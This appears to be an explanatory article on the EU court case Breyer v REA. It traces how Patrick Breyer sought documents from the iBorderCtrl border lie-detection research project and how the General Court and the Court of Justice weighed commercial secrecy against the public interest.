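# Breyer v REA: the court case over access to the iBorderCtrl documents

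## The project, the request for documents and the refusal

*Breyer v REA* is a court case about public access to the documents of iBorderCtrl, a research project that tested automated lie detection for travellers entering the European Union. Patrick Breyer, a German jurist and civil liberties activist, asked for the documents in November 2018. The European Research Executive Agency (REA), the EU body that managed the project's grant, withheld most of them, citing the commercial interests of the consortium of companies, universities and public bodies that carried out the project. On 15 December 2021 the General Court, the EU court that first hears such cases, annulled part of the refusal (Case T-158/19). Breyer appealed to the Court of Justice, which rules on points of law only, and lost on 7 September 2023 (Case C-135/22 P).

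### What iBorderCtrl was

REA and the consortium signed grant agreement 700626 in April 2016, for 36 months from 1 September 2016. The money came from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. According to *iBorderCtrl*, a profile by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, the EU paid the entire budget of €4,501,877.50. The EU General Court's *Sitzungsbericht* (2020), its report for the hearing, lists seven technologies that the consortium worked on. The Automatic Deception Detection System looked for signs of lying in a traveller's face, and the Risk Based Assessment Tool classified travellers by risk. The other five were a tool for checking whether documents are genuine, a biometric module, a face-matching tool, a detector for people hiding in vehicles, and an analytics tool that searched the collected data for patterns.

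CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, describes a procedure with two stages. Before the journey, travellers would register and answer questions from an animated border guard while software analysed their behaviour for deception. At the border, an officer with a portable unit would check documents and faces, with a second round of lie detection. In *Klageschrift*, the application that opened the court case, Breyer (2019) added that the officer would see a risk score based partly on the lie detection result. REA took its final decision on the documents in January 2019, when field trials were about to start. *AI-controlled checks to boost security* (2019), a CORDIS article from the same month, announced six months of tests at four crossing points in Greece, Latvia and Hungary.

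Work on the lie detector began before the project. Staff at Manchester Metropolitan University, a member of the consortium, developed a system called Silent Talker between 2000 and 2002, patented it, and founded a company to sell it in 2015. Breyer's application cites two of their published tests. In a simulated theft, the system correctly distinguished truth from deception 80% of the time among 15 people who had not known the questions beforehand. In a later test with 30 participants, about packing a suitcase, it recognised 75.5% of true answers and 73.6% of false ones. The samples were too small to show how it would perform on the mixed population at a border.

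REA described iBorderCtrl as research that tried out new technologies in controlled scenarios and did not aim to create a working system with real customers. Answering for the European Commission in *Parliamentary question*, Johansson (2020) likewise called deception detection one of several components under study. But Breyer's application gives the project's target as technology readiness level 7, which he explained as a prototype tested in practical use. In D4.1, a software report that AlgorithmWatch later obtained, the consortium wrote of one day putting "real products on the market". These descriptions can both be true, since a research project can stop at a prototype and leave its members to sell the products. REA relied on both, stressing the distance from practical use when critics raised fundamental rights and the market value when it refused the documents.

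### How the access regulation works

EU citizens, and anyone who lives or has a registered office in a member state, have a treaty right of access to documents held by EU bodies. Regulation 1049/2001, the access regulation, sets out how that right works and its limits. The EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the judgment in Breyer's case, describes a test that amounts to five questions.

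1. Does the body hold the document? The right covers whatever the body has drawn up or received and still possesses, in all its areas of activity. A report by a research consortium therefore counts once REA has it.
2. Does one of the exceptions in Article 4 apply? The one that mattered here is the first indent of Article 4(2), the commercial-interests exception, which also protects intellectual property.
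3. Would disclosure do concrete and actual harm to the protected interest? A document does not qualify merely because it concerns a company's business. The body has to explain how release could cause the damage, and the risk must be real rather than hypothetical.
4. Does the harm come from the whole document or only from parts of it? Where blacking out some passages is enough, Article 4(6) obliges the body to release the rest. This is partial access.
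5. Does an overriding public interest require disclosure all the same? If it does, the body must release the document even though someone's commercial interests will suffer.

Because the exceptions depart from a general rule of openness, the courts read them narrowly. Under Article 6(1), applicants do not have to say why they want a document. Requiring them to justify each request would conflict with the regulation's aim of providing the widest possible access.

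The request procedure has two stages. An applicant who receives a full or partial refusal can send a confirmatory application, asking the same body to reconsider. After a second refusal, and only then, the applicant can go to the EU courts or to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies. The EU General Court said this arrangement is meant to deal with requests quickly and to settle disagreements amicably before anyone sues.

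### From the first request to the final refusal

Breyer wrote to the Commission on 5 November 2018, and the Commission passed the request to REA two days later. He asked for all documents on the project's authorisation and for 15 deliverables, the numbered documents that the consortium had to give REA as the work went on. The deliverables he requested were the ethics, legal, requirements, communication and progress reports. He left out several of the more technical or commercial deliverables that he knew existed, including the software platform, the integration plan and the early business plan.

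REA replied on 23 November. One deliverable, the yearly communication report D7.6, was already public. REA released part of D3.1, on devices for collecting data, and refused access to the other thirteen to protect the privacy of people involved in the project and the commercial interests of the consortium's members.

Three days later Breyer sent his confirmatory application. He answered the privacy objection by accepting that REA could black out the names of individuals. On commercial interests, he argued that the public was paying for the project, that many details were already known, and that reports on ethics, law or communication strategy contained little or no intellectual property. He also explained why he wanted the documents, though the regulation did not require him to. He wrote that the public had an overriding interest in learning whether its money was funding unethical or unlawful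 intrusions into privacy, and that he intended to use the documents in politics and in the media. These reasons mattered legally because they were relevant to the last of the five questions.

REA made its final decision on 17 January 2019. It released parts of two communication plans, D7.3 and D7.8, and a new version of D3.1 in which different passages were legible. It refused the rest, this time only on commercial grounds. Of the 15 deliverables, one was public, three were partly released and eleven remained withheld.

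| Deliverables | Subject | REA's position in January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| D1.1, D1.2, D2.3 | Ethics adviser's first report; ethics of profiling and the risk of stigmatisation; legal and ethical review | Refused |
| D1.3 | Details of the ethics adviser | Refused |
| D2.1, D2.2 | Requirements analysis; system architecture and components | Refused |
| D8.1 | Quality management plan | Refused |
| D8.3, D8.4, D8.5, D8.7 | Two periodic progress reports and two annual reports | Refused |
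| D3.1 | Specifications of data collection devices | Partial access |
| D7.3, D7.8 | First and second communication plans | Partial access |
| D7.6 | Yearly communication report | Already public |

Neither reply dealt with the documents on the project's authorisation. REA later explained that it had assumed Breyer no longer wanted them because he had not mentioned them in his confirmatory application. It added that he was free to ask again. The EU General Court rejected this, because Breyer had expressly tied his second application to the first and had withdrawn nothing. It also held that a failure to answer is not a refusal, and that being able to apply again does not make up for an incomplete examination of the original request. The court therefore annulled the decision on this point. This was a clear but procedural win for Breyer, since it established that REA owed him an answer without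 deciding what the answer should be.

### REA's reasons

In its January decision, REA relied on the commercial-interests exception, read together with Regulation 1290/2013 and the grant agreement. The regulation sets the Horizon 2020 rules on participation and the publication of results, and its Article 3 protects information that participants hand over as confidential. The grant agreement applied this protection by binding the parties to secrecy during the 36-month project and for four years afterwards, until the end of August 2023. An annex to the agreement marked all but one of the undisclosed deliverables as confidential, and the remaining one, D8.7, was marked confidential when the consortium submitted it.

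REA called the contents "inside knowledge" of the consortium and predicted four harms from disclosure. Competitors could anticipate the members' strategies and weak points, particularly in bidding for public contracts. They could copy the consortium's know-how, methods and intellectual property to improve their own products, or gain an unfair lead in seeking patents and approvals. The members could lose access to investors, because in a highly competitive field the information would keep its commercial value only if it stayed secret. Because the material was sensitive, releasing it could also damage the reputation of the members and of people connected with them.

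In his application, Breyer accepted that competitors might benefit from the documents, but argued that this would be justified because the public had paid for all of the work and would gain from competition over the best technology. He also disputed that the system was worth money only while its workings stayed secret. In his view, a public authority should want independent scientists to check such a technology before buying it. He said REA had offered no intelligible facts to support its argument about reputation. REA answered that the ethics reports dealt with particular features of the project, not general questions, so releasing them could hurt the people and institutions behind it.

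The fourth harm, damage to reputation, differs from the others. A rival could clearly profit from a technical specification, but an ethics report damages a reputation only if it contains something unflattering or if readers misuse it. Breyer said he wanted the documents for informed criticism.

### The proceedings before the General Court

The General Court received the action on 15 March 2019. Breyer was not yet a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) then or when he requested the documents, although his own later account, *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, calls him an MEP when describing the filing. The application describes him as a candidate of the German Pirate Party, and the European election followed in May 2019. The biographical note in *EU-funded technology violates fundamental rights* (Breyer, 2021) dates his seat to 2019. His earlier term in the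 state parliament of Schleswig-Holstein had ended in 2017. He therefore made the request with the same right of access as any other citizen.

Breyer had addressed both of his applications to the Commission and named it as defendant. In June 2019 the Commission objected that the action was inadmissible. In an order of 12 November 2019, the court treated the action as one against REA, which had taken the decision, so the court did not need to rule on the objection.

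The parties also disputed who could take part in the border trials. Breyer argued that anyone could, including competitors, so the workings of the system were hardly secret. REA replied in its last written pleading that only border guards and project staff had participated. In June 2020 Breyer submitted extracts from websites to rebut this. REA argued that they were late, but the court admitted them because they answered a point REA had not made before.

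On 26 November 2020 the court ordered REA to produce the grant agreement and the unredacted text of every document it had withheld in whole or in part. REA complied. The court's rules of procedure allowed the judges, but not Breyer, to read these texts. The judges could therefore check REA's claims against the documents, while Breyer had to argue from titles, published material and guesswork. In his pleadings, for example, he wrote that the ethics and legal reports "presumably" contained no trade secrets.

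Breyer, by this time an MEP, also put written questions to the Commission about the lie detector. Johansson replied in 2020 that detailed results were not yet available and that public research reports would follow later that year. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, noted in its report *EU secrecy of border control lie detector research project examined in court* that his questions about false accusations and discrimination were still unanswered before the hearing.

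At the hearing on 5 February 2021, Patrick Breyer's lawyer, Jonas Breyer (2021), told the judges in *Einführungsvortrag Rechtsanwalt Jonas Breyer (Klägerseite) in der mündlichen Verhandlung* that the EU was paying the full cost of developing a technology that carried high risks and raised basic ethical questions. According to Patrick Breyer, REA's lawyer replied that "democratic control of research funding is not necessary", since research and development did not yet concern the use of the technology. Patrick Breyer was REA's opponent in the case, but the argument he reports fits REA's description of the project as research without real customers. The court closed the oral stage later in February, reopened it in April to admit further documents from Patrick Breyer and take REA's comments on them, and closed it for good on 16 June 2021.

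## Which information the court treated as commercially sensitive

The EU General Court gave judgment on 15 December 2021. It had to rule on the authorisation documents, about which REA had never replied, and on the 14 deliverables that REA had withheld in whole or in part.

### The unanswered part of the request

The court first considered the authorisation documents, because that dispute concerned the scope of the request. Breyer had asked for the consortium's funding application, the papers approving it and the grant agreement. He won on this point because REA had never answered that part of his request.

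An EU body must examine a request completely from its first reply onwards. REA had decided nothing about the authorisation documents, so the second stage of the procedure had never begun for them, and Breyer did not have to raise this omission in his confirmatory application. The court also took his offer to let REA black out names as a sign that he still wanted all the documents.

Breyer's right to sue depended in part on whether REA had refused access to the documents or had just not answered. If a new request were a sufficient remedy for a missing answer, an agency could keep difficult documents from the judges by leaving them out of its reply. According to the EU General Court's report for the hearing, Breyer also pointed out that REA never claimed that releasing these documents would harm anyone's commercial interests.

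### Two regulations and a contract

The court first had to decide which rules applied to the deliverables. REA argued that the Horizon 2020 rules protected the consortium's documents more than the access regulation did. Participants give REA innovative solutions and sensitive business information so that it can evaluate and check their projects. REA said researchers would be less willing to take part if outsiders could then obtain this material.

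Breyer replied that only the access regulation counted and that a contract could not override it. He also found support in the texts REA relied on. Article 3 of the Horizon 2020 rules protects confidential information subject to the terms of the grant agreement. Under Article 36.1 of that agreement, the duty of secrecy ends where EU or national law requires disclosure, and Breyer considered the access regulation such a law. He argued that the consortium members had signed this clause, so a release could not surprise them, and that the commercial-interests exception would still protect them where they deserved it. REA answered that the clause merely confirmed that the contract did not depart from mandatory law.

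The court accepted neither position in full. Neither regulation contains a rule giving it precedence over the other, so REA had to apply both in a way that gave each some effect. On Breyer's reading, the exception would have left Article 3 protecting almost nothing, because the access regulation covers every document that REA holds. REA was therefore right to take the confidentiality terms into account.

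In paragraph 71, however, the court held that a "confidential" label indicates that the content is sensitive for the participant concerned, but cannot justify a refusal by itself. REA still has to examine whether the exception covers all of the document or only part of it. The court considered REA's worry about researchers unfounded, because this examination already weighs their legitimate interests against the public's right of access. The judgment contains no evidence about how researchers actually behave, so the court relied on its own expectation in rejecting REA's.

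For some categories of document, the EU courts allow a general presumption that disclosure would do harm, so the body holding them need not assess each one. REA also asked the court to consider such a presumption for papers that participants submit as confidential. It cited *Technion*, a 2015 judgment in which the General Court had allowed a refusal of this kind. Breyer objected that *Technion* concerned audits, which depend on secrecy to secure cooperation and truthful answers.

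The court did not decide who was right, because the argument was irrelevant to this case. An agency can choose whether to rely on a presumption, and REA had not done so in its decision of January 2019. It had examined the documents one by one, as it confirmed at the hearing. An agency that relies on a presumption from the start can still make the argument.

The confidentiality labels in the grant agreement mattered less than REA had hoped. The court found no valid reason for withholding D1.3, although it was marked confidential. D8.7 stayed entirely secret without such a label. D3.1 was not marked confidential either, but the consortium was to assess its sensitivity before any release, and its status was being changed to confidential when Breyer made his request. The court allowed REA to take that into account too, but ordered a wider release.

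### Whether universities and publicly funded projects have commercial interests

The commercial-interests exception covers more than trade secrets. It also protects sensitive information about matters such as business strategy, commercial relationships and working methods, and information that reveals a company's particular expertise. This greatly weakened Breyer's argument, which he made about one document after another, that REA had not shown any trade secret.

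Breyer also argued that the consortium had no legal personality and that many of its members were universities or scientific institutions, which by their nature had no commercial interests. This argument could have decided whether the ethics and legal reports were released, because D2.3 was written by a university and, according to REA, so were D1.2 and contributions to D1.1. The court replied that REA had considered the interests of the individual members and, citing a 2010 judgment, that universities can pursue commercial activities. It did not identify which member stood to lose from the release of which report.

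Public funding did not remove the members' interests either. Under Article 41 of the Horizon 2020 rules, a project's results belong to the participants who produce them. Article 42 requires participants to consider protecting results that could have a commercial use, and to protect them where this is possible, reasonable and justified. The regulation defines "results" to include data, knowledge and information, contrary to Breyer's argument that one can own only physical things.

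Breyer also compared the situation with medicines, where market exclusivity can keep rival products out for ten years. The court was not persuaded that such legal protection made secrecy unnecessary. Some results do not qualify for a patent or similar right, and even where such a right exists, an agency may have good grounds for withholding the documents. REA had argued that if the documents were released, owners would have to watch for infringements and enforce their rights.

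Two smaller arguments failed because neither a document's date nor the labour behind it determines whether its contents are commercially sensitive. Breyer had said that documents from the beginning of the project could hardly contain trade secrets, and REA had stressed how much time the members had spent on the documents. Breyer's argument that the public had paid for the research belonged to the later question of an overriding public interest.

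### The results for the 14 deliverables

REA argued that the court should not consider partial access because Breyer had first raised it in his reply, after the application that defined the dispute. The court found that Breyer had already argued in the application that REA could release various parts of the documents without harming the consortium. Eight of his nine successes on the deliverables depended on this ruling.

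| Deliverables | REA's position in January 2019 | Court's result | Paragraphs of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1.3, details of the ethics adviser | Refused | Refusal of full access annulled | 126–131 |
| D1.1, D1.2, D2.3, ethics and legal reports | Refused | Partial access due | 110–125 |
| D2.1, requirements analysis | Refused | Partial access due | 132–142 |
| D2.2, system architecture | Refused | Partial access due | 143–147 |
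| D3.1, data collection devices | Partial access | Wider access due | 148–154 |
| D7.3, D7.8, communication plans | Partial access | Wider access due | 155–167 |
| D8.1, quality management plan | Refused | Refusal upheld | 168–173 |
| D8.3, D8.4, D8.5, D8.7, progress and annual reports | Refused | Refusal upheld | 174–179 |

REA's decision described D1.3 as an ethical and legal assessment of the project's technology, but the judges found that it contained the adviser's curriculum vitae and a letter accepting the appointment. REA argued in court that identifying the adviser would damage the adviser's independence and commercial interests. But its decision had mentioned only the interests of the consortium's members, and the adviser worked for none of them. Breyer had already agreed to the removal of personal data, and REA had not explained why it could not release the rest, such as the description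 of the adviser's tasks.

### The line through the ethics and legal reports

D1.1, D1.2 and D2.3 show most clearly how the court separated protected from unprotected information. Breyer said the documents dealt with general questions that would arise whatever the design of the system. REA said they were tailored to iBorderCtrl. The judges read them and found that each side was right about part of the text.

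Much of the text was specific to iBorderCtrl. In D1.1, the ethics adviser explained how the developers should handle ethical and legal concerns in each component, during the research and in any later commercial use. D1.2 covered profiling, the risk of stigmatising individuals and groups, and the software's false positives and false negatives, and gave a first list of risks and countermeasures. D2.3 explained how the consortium applied EU and national law to each of its technologies. The court held that these passages referred to the consortium members' know-how, methods and strategies, or allowed a reader to work them out. Because competitors could profit from this information, REA was entitled to apply the exception for commercial interests.

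The same reports also described EU border policy and the debate about strengthening controls with new technology, summarised international, EU and national law on data protection and fundamental rights, and discussed general issues raised by automated lie detection and risk assessment. This background drew on public sources, with links to websites. None of it revealed how iBorderCtrl worked, and the court held that REA had been wrong to withhold it.

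REA's fallback argument was that compiling such material is "intellectual work" and reflects know-how. The court applied the added-value test from *Deza v ECHA*, a January 2017 judgment in a dispute with the European Chemicals Agency over documents a company had filed when applying to use a chemical substance. Under that test, a compilation of public information can have commercial value, but someone has to show what the compiler added. The work must include assessments that lead to new scientific conclusions, or to thinking about an innovative strategy that gives the company an advantage over its competitors. REA had shown neither. Its decision did not claim that the background sections were worth more than their sources, and in court it made the argument only in general terms.

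REA's argument about reputational harm also failed, because it did not explain how releasing the reports, particularly their general sections, would damage anyone's reputation. Even if REA meant that the mere existence of ethical concerns was damaging, anyone could infer from the project's public aims that a system collecting information about travellers with new technology would raise such concerns. That inference was neither a trade secret nor sensitive business information. The court did not hold that reputational harm can never count, and did not need to, because know-how was enough to protect the specific passages.

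This division is of limited help to critics of the project. REA had to release the sections that an outsider could most easily have written without seeing the documents, but it could keep secret the analysis of wrongful accusations by this particular software. Breyer had argued that the ethical risks of a technology are not in themselves a trade secret. He cited a recommendation by the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights that authorities publish human rights impact assessments before using artificial intelligence. REA objected that the recommendation was not binding and did not apply to a project that a public body merely funds. The court did not address the recommendation in this part of its reasoning. A discussion of risk fell under the exception if it drew on information about the system's components and methods.

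### Technical documents and communication plans

The court took the same approach to D2.1, the requirements analysis. It treated the system's architecture, the methods used to survey border authorities and the conclusions drawn from the answers as know-how. It considered the border procedures of the participating states a public matter, and the overview of existing technology a description of the state of the art. REA objected that the overview could reveal which technologies the consortium was considering. The court found this insufficient, especially since REA had already released similar descriptions in D3.1.

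D2.2 set out how the consortium would build its seven technologies and fit them together. The court protected this information, but REA had to release the passages that repeated or summarised the public parts of D2.1 and D2.3, because information that was unprotected in one document could not be protected in another.

The unredacted text of D3.1 again contradicted REA's account. Some of the blacked-out passages described products on the market that might be useful, although REA had said that the passages described technology used in the project. The court ordered the release of these objective descriptions and rejected the idea that technical content is sensitive because it is technical. The consortium's recommendations about which products would suit the system best remained protected, because its members had combined public information with their own experience or applied their own criteria.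 These recommendations come close to an example of the added value that the other compilations lacked.

In the communication plans, D7.3 and D7.8, the court treated only the passages on approaching possible business partners as commercially sensitive, because they revealed commercial strategy. REA could not explain why the passages it had blacked out on promoting the project to other audiences were more sensitive than similar ones it had released. It acknowledged that these contacts did not involve negotiations over sales or licences. A competitor might use the information to promote its own system to the same people, but the court did not count this as harm to the members' commercial interests.

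### The documents protected in full

Breyer asked for at least extracts from the management and progress reports (D8.3, D8.4, D8.5 and D8.7), but the court upheld REA's refusal in full. It held that all the information in them reflected the consortium members' know-how. The reports described the state of the work after 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, including which member had done what, how the consortium measured its progress and which techniques it planned to use. REA argued that a competitor could learn from them which steps had proved unnecessary, estimate the investment required and develop a similar product faster and more cheaply.

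The General Court reached the same conclusion about D8.1, the quality management plan, which allocated responsibilities and set performance indicators and procedures for managing risk. Its reasoning was noticeably thinner than for the ethics reports. According to REA, the annexes to D8.1 included templates for agendas and minutes. The court did not explain why it protected these too, although blank templates seem to reveal little expertise. Breyer did not contest on appeal that the exception covered the documents still withheld, according to *Breyer Case*, a note on the 2023 ruling by the law firm De Bandt. The Court of Justice therefore never reviewed the General Court's decision on which information the exception covered.

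### What REA had to do after the annulment

The General Court did not release any document or mark the passages that REA had to disclose, because it could not take REA's place (paragraph 180). REA had to make a new decision that followed the court's reasoning, and answer the request for the authorisation documents for the first time. This left REA to separate general discussion from project-specific assessment, sometimes within a single chapter. Breyer said in a September 2023 press release, *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, that the judgment had led to the release of many documents, some complete and others partly blacked out.

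## Whether the public interest outweighed commercial secrecy

The General Court found some of the information commercially sensitive, including the analysis of false positives and false negatives in D1.2. It then had to decide whether an overriding public interest required REA to release that information anyway.

### Breyer's six public interests

Breyer had raised public funding and privacy in his confirmatory application. In court he expanded these points into six public interests, which the EU General Court set out in its report for the hearing.

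1. Public funding: society should have access to the results of research that it pays for. Breyer relied on Article 43(2) of the Horizon 2020 rules, which obliges participants to disseminate their results.
2. Scientific scrutiny: results count as scientific only if others can discuss, criticise, test and reproduce them. Researchers disagreed about whether visual lie detection works at all, and Breyer did not want its study left to people with their own interest in its use.
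3. Ethics and fundamental rights: outsiders needed the data to judge how reliable the technology was and to rule out discrimination.
4. The media: the large number of press reports showed that journalists had an interest in the documents.
5. Democratic debate: border authorities could not use the system without a new legal basis, so the public needed the full documents to discuss whether automated lie detection was desirable.
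6. The budget: the EU should not pay for research into technology that the law forbids it to use, or that it ought to reject on political grounds.

The six arguments overlap, and some are much stronger than others. Press coverage shows that people are curious about a project, but hardly that they need its internal reports, and the argument from public funding applies to everything in Horizon 2020. The scientific and fundamental rights arguments were more specific, because the protected passages themselves covered whether this lie detector worked and whom it might wrongly identify as lying.

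Breyer also argued that the commercial interests in secrecy deserved less weight. He said that much about the system was already public, and that the project seemed to test and combine existing technology more than it developed anything new. He added that patents already protected the system and that releasing reports would not affect the copyright in its program code. He argued that even if disclosure weakened some members' competitive position and reduced their expected profits, it would not devalue their inventions. He considered the public interest most obvious for documents with little connection to trade secrets, such as the ethical and legal assessments, the communication plans and the quality management plan.

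Breyer conceded that participants might omit some information from their reports if they knew the public could read them. He did not think this justified secrecy, because REA had no legitimate claim to know more about publicly funded research than the public that paid for it. Exclusive access would also let officials base legislative proposals on information that lawmakers and the public could not see. But the concession was awkward for his case, because an agency that receives less complete reports is also less likely to notice ethical problems.

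### REA's case for secrecy

REA replied that the Horizon 2020 rules and the grant agreement already balanced these interests. Participants had to disseminate their results, anyone could read the peer-reviewed publications, and REA usually published summaries of completed projects. EU bodies and member states had a separate right of access to results. In return, participants could keep sensitive information confidential. In REA's view, a further right of access to every controversial project would upset the balance the EU's lawmakers had chosen.

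REA acknowledged to the court that the open access obligation covered only peer-reviewed scientific publications. The duty to disseminate results and REA's own right to use project documents for publicity were both subject to confidentiality.

REA also treated the merits of the project as a separate question from access to its documents. Experts had assessed the project's value, relevance and ethics before it won funding, and REA saw no duty to check whether scientists accepted the methods when it handled a request for documents. It called the claim that the funding lacked democratic legitimacy obviously wrong, because both the evaluation and the award followed rules made by the EU legislature. In its decision of January 2019, REA had also said that iBorderCtrl was still running, was only testing technology and already took fundamental rights into account.

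According to Breyer's press briefing, REA also feared that public comments taken out of context could put pressure on those responsible and endanger the completion and marketing of the technology. This reason is weaker than the others. Criticism that keeps a product off the market may be unfair, but an informed debate may also rightly lead to that result.

### The General Court's balancing

In paragraphs 185 to 188 of its judgment, the EU General Court explained that REA had to justify applying the exception, but Breyer had to point to specific circumstances showing that disclosure mattered more than the protected interest. He could rely on the aims of the access regulation, such as citizens' participation in decisions and the accountability of the administration, but he had to show that transparency was especially important in the particular situation, not just appeal to it in general terms.

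That is a demanding standard for an applicant who, unlike the judges, had not seen the documents. The judges had assessed the deliverables one by one when deciding which information was commercially sensitive, but they did not do so when weighing the public interest.

The court addressed the arguments about public funding, science and the media together. It agreed that the public has an interest in the results of EU-funded projects, but found that the Horizon 2020 rules and the grant agreement already served that interest. Participants had to disseminate their results, especially through scientific publications, and send REA publishable summaries with their periodic reports. EU bodies and member states could obtain results to develop and monitor policy. The court found that Breyer had not shown this system to be inadequate.

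The court gave two reasons why ethical concerns did not outweigh commercial secrecy. First, EU law and the grant agreement required the participants to respect fundamental rights and the Commission to monitor whether they did. The project therefore had to include legal and ethical assessments, which an independent ethics adviser evaluated. Second, iBorderCtrl only tested technology. Breyer did not claim that the project had violated the rights of people who took part in the pilot tests. He was concerned that the technology might later be used on real travellers, and the court expected the published results to address this concern.

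The court made its largest concession to Breyer in paragraph 200, where it agreed that the public has an interest in an informed, democratic debate about whether such control technologies are desirable and whether public money should fund them, and that this interest deserves protection. But because iBorderCtrl was only a research project, the court thought people could base that debate on the published results.

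The court added that transparency carries less weight for an EU body's administrative activity than for its legislative activity, and it classed the iBorderCtrl documents as administrative. Managing a grant is not lawmaking, even if border authorities would later need a new law to use the technology. The court concluded that the public interests Breyer invoked did not prevail, either separately or together.

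### Publication rules with the same limits

The EU General Court treated publication as an adequate substitute for access to the documents. But it also noted, in paragraph 194, that the duty to disseminate results is subject to restrictions that protect intellectual property, security or other legitimate interests. REA must respect confidentiality when it publishes information, and the summaries it approves must preserve the consortium's commercial interests. Information that competitors could exploit is therefore likely to be missing from both the publications and the released documents. Open access does little to help, because it lets people read a peer-reviewed article once one exists but does not determine what the researchers put into it.

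A debate about lie detection depends on how often the software is wrong and about whom, and a summary of results does not have to include either. This weakens the defence of the court that the public needs results and not the working papers behind them, though that defence would be enough for many projects. The court cited the rules on publication without naming any publication from iBorderCtrl, although the 36-month project had ended more than two years before the judgment.

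This has a legal explanation, because EU courts normally judge a decision by the facts that existed when the agency made it. In January 2019 the project was still running. But that also meant there were no final results to debate, so under the court's answer the public had to wait for them. The delay weakened Breyer's budget argument most, because a debate about whether to fund a project is much less useful after the EU has spent the money.

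The court also gave more weight to future commercial harm than to future harm to travellers. It protected know-how because competitors might use it in their own products, but discounted the risks to travellers because no border authority was using the system yet. These positions are compatible, because know-how can lose its value as soon as it is released, while a traveller could be wrongly accused at the border only after several further decisions. Even so, a design is easier to change in response to criticism during development than after a government has bought the product.

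### Two readings of the 2021 judgment

Patrick Breyer called the judgment a partial success. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, read it more favourably in its immediate reaction, the press release *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*. Relying on paragraph 200, EDRi welcomed the court's recognition of a public interest in democratic oversight of surveillance technology and in questioning whether public money should fund it. It acknowledged that the court still protected some of the project's commercial interests.

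ARTICLE 19 (2021), a human rights organisation that works on freedom of expression, was more critical in *EU: Risky biometric technology projects must be transparent from the start*. It welcomed the finding that an agency cannot refuse access by making generic claims about commercial interests, but objected that the court had recognised the need for democratic oversight while suggesting that this should begin only after projects had ended. ARTICLE 19 wanted wide access from the first phases, especially where taxpayers fund the work. It regards emotion recognition as pseudoscience and wants it banned completely, so it thinks debate should begin before such a system is finished.

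EDRi described the principle correctly, but paragraph 200 did not lead to the release of any protected passage. ARTICLE 19 described the practical effect better, though it slightly overstated what the court had said. The grant agreement requires participants to disseminate results as soon as possible, which can be before a project ends, and the court did not set the end of the project as the starting date. Waiting until then fits more closely with REA's decision, which relied on summaries of completed projects.

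### The appeal

Breyer appealed on 25 February 2022. In his announcement, *Breyer appeals court ruling on secretive EU AI „video lie detector“ research*, he objected to giving "commercial interests in selling dystopian Big Brother technology" priority over people's right to determine their own future. ARTICLE 19 supported him and expected the outcome to set a precedent for transparency in border technology.

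Breyer no longer disputed the scope of the exception, so the outcome depended on whether the public interest outweighed commercial secrecy. According to his press briefing, he argued that the public interest arises at the start of the research phase and cannot legitimately be postponed until the project is complete. He also argued that published summaries could not satisfy scientists, the media or the general public. These arguments directly addressed the gap in the General Court's reasoning.

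The law firm De Bandt gives the most detailed account of the ruling of 7 September 2023. The Court of Justice accepted that an EU-funded project to develop new technology can create a genuine public interest in access, but considered this ground too general to outweigh the reasons for secrecy, so Breyer lost the argument that would have helped the most future applicants.

The Court of Justice then found two errors in the General Court's reasoning. First, the General Court had counted the right of EU bodies and member states to obtain information about results as one way the system served the public interest. But officials receive this information for policy purposes and must keep it confidential, whereas the access regulation opens documents to all citizens. The two rights have different beneficiaries and purposes, so a minister's access to a report does not help a journalist or scientist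 who wants to check it.

The General Court's second error was to rely on the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice said that this duty creates no presumption that the participants have complied with it, and does not rule out an overriding public interest. It added that the duty cannot justify refusing access to documents that people need to check whether the participants and the EU institutions have met their obligations. This correction also undermines part of REA's original decision, in which the agency answered Breyer by saying that the project took fundamental rights into account.

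Breyer still lost because the Court of Justice considered that the General Court had included both arguments only for completeness. An error in such an argument does not overturn a judgment if the remaining reasons support the same result. On the public's interest in the research, the remaining reason was the system for publishing results. On fundamental rights, the General Court had also reasoned that iBorderCtrl only tested technology and that Breyer was concerned about that technology's future use.

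This was a generous reading of the judgment under appeal. The General Court had not called either argument secondary, and had presented the duty to respect fundamental rights as one of its two answers on ethics. The outcome also meant that the publication system still counted as a sufficient answer, even with all its exceptions for confidential information. Breyer had shown that two of the reasons for the General Court's conclusion were unsound, but not that transparency was important enough in his case to prevail.

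### What the appeal ruling changed

De Bandt called the ruling a "first step" towards recognising an overriding public interest, after earlier cases in which the EU courts had been reluctant to do so. That fairly describes the reasoning, since an agency that cites a project's ethical obligations must now expect the reply that the public may want to verify that they are met. But the step is small, because the Court of Justice identified no circumstances in which the interest in verification would outweigh a commercial one. The trade publication Biometric Update treated the outcome mainly as a defeat for Breyer in *EU court rules research can be trade secret in lie detector biometrics*, but reported that he claimed a qualified win.

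Breyer based his claim on three principles that, according to his press release, the Court of Justice had laid down. An agency may withhold as trade secrets only the "tools and technologies" developed in a project, the results of a project are not automatically trade secrets, and the public can have a right of access even while a project is running. De Bandt's account of the ruling mentioned none of them.

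The second and third principles fit the 2021 judgment well, because the General Court refused to treat a confidentiality label as decisive and found that REA should have released parts of the documents in January 2019, during the project. The first principle is harder to accept as Breyer worded it, because the court also protected material other than tools and technologies, including the whole quality management plan, and the appeal did not change that.

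Breyer also wrote that the Court of Justice had refused wider access for lack of "special urgency". The phrase probably refers to the established requirement that transparency be especially important in the particular situation, not to a deadline or an emergency. A project does not meet that requirement just by being controversial.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2023 of Regulation (EC)* (2024), its annual review of the access regulation, listed the ruling, citing paragraphs 94–95 and 105–106, as one of two that had clarified the concept of an overriding public interest. The other, *Aeris Invest v European Central Bank*, also dismissed the appeal.

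Two non-profit organisations did succeed with this argument on 5 March 2024, in a dispute over technical standards for toy safety. They want everyone to have free access to the law and had challenged the Commission's refusal to release the standards, as Agence Europe's *European harmonised technical standards on toy safety must be accessible to public* reported. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys should be* (2024), they succeeded because the standards form part of EU law, owing to their legal effects. The iBorderCtrl reports had no such effects, and Breyer wanted them for a debate about a law that did not yet exist.

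## What became public and what the case changed

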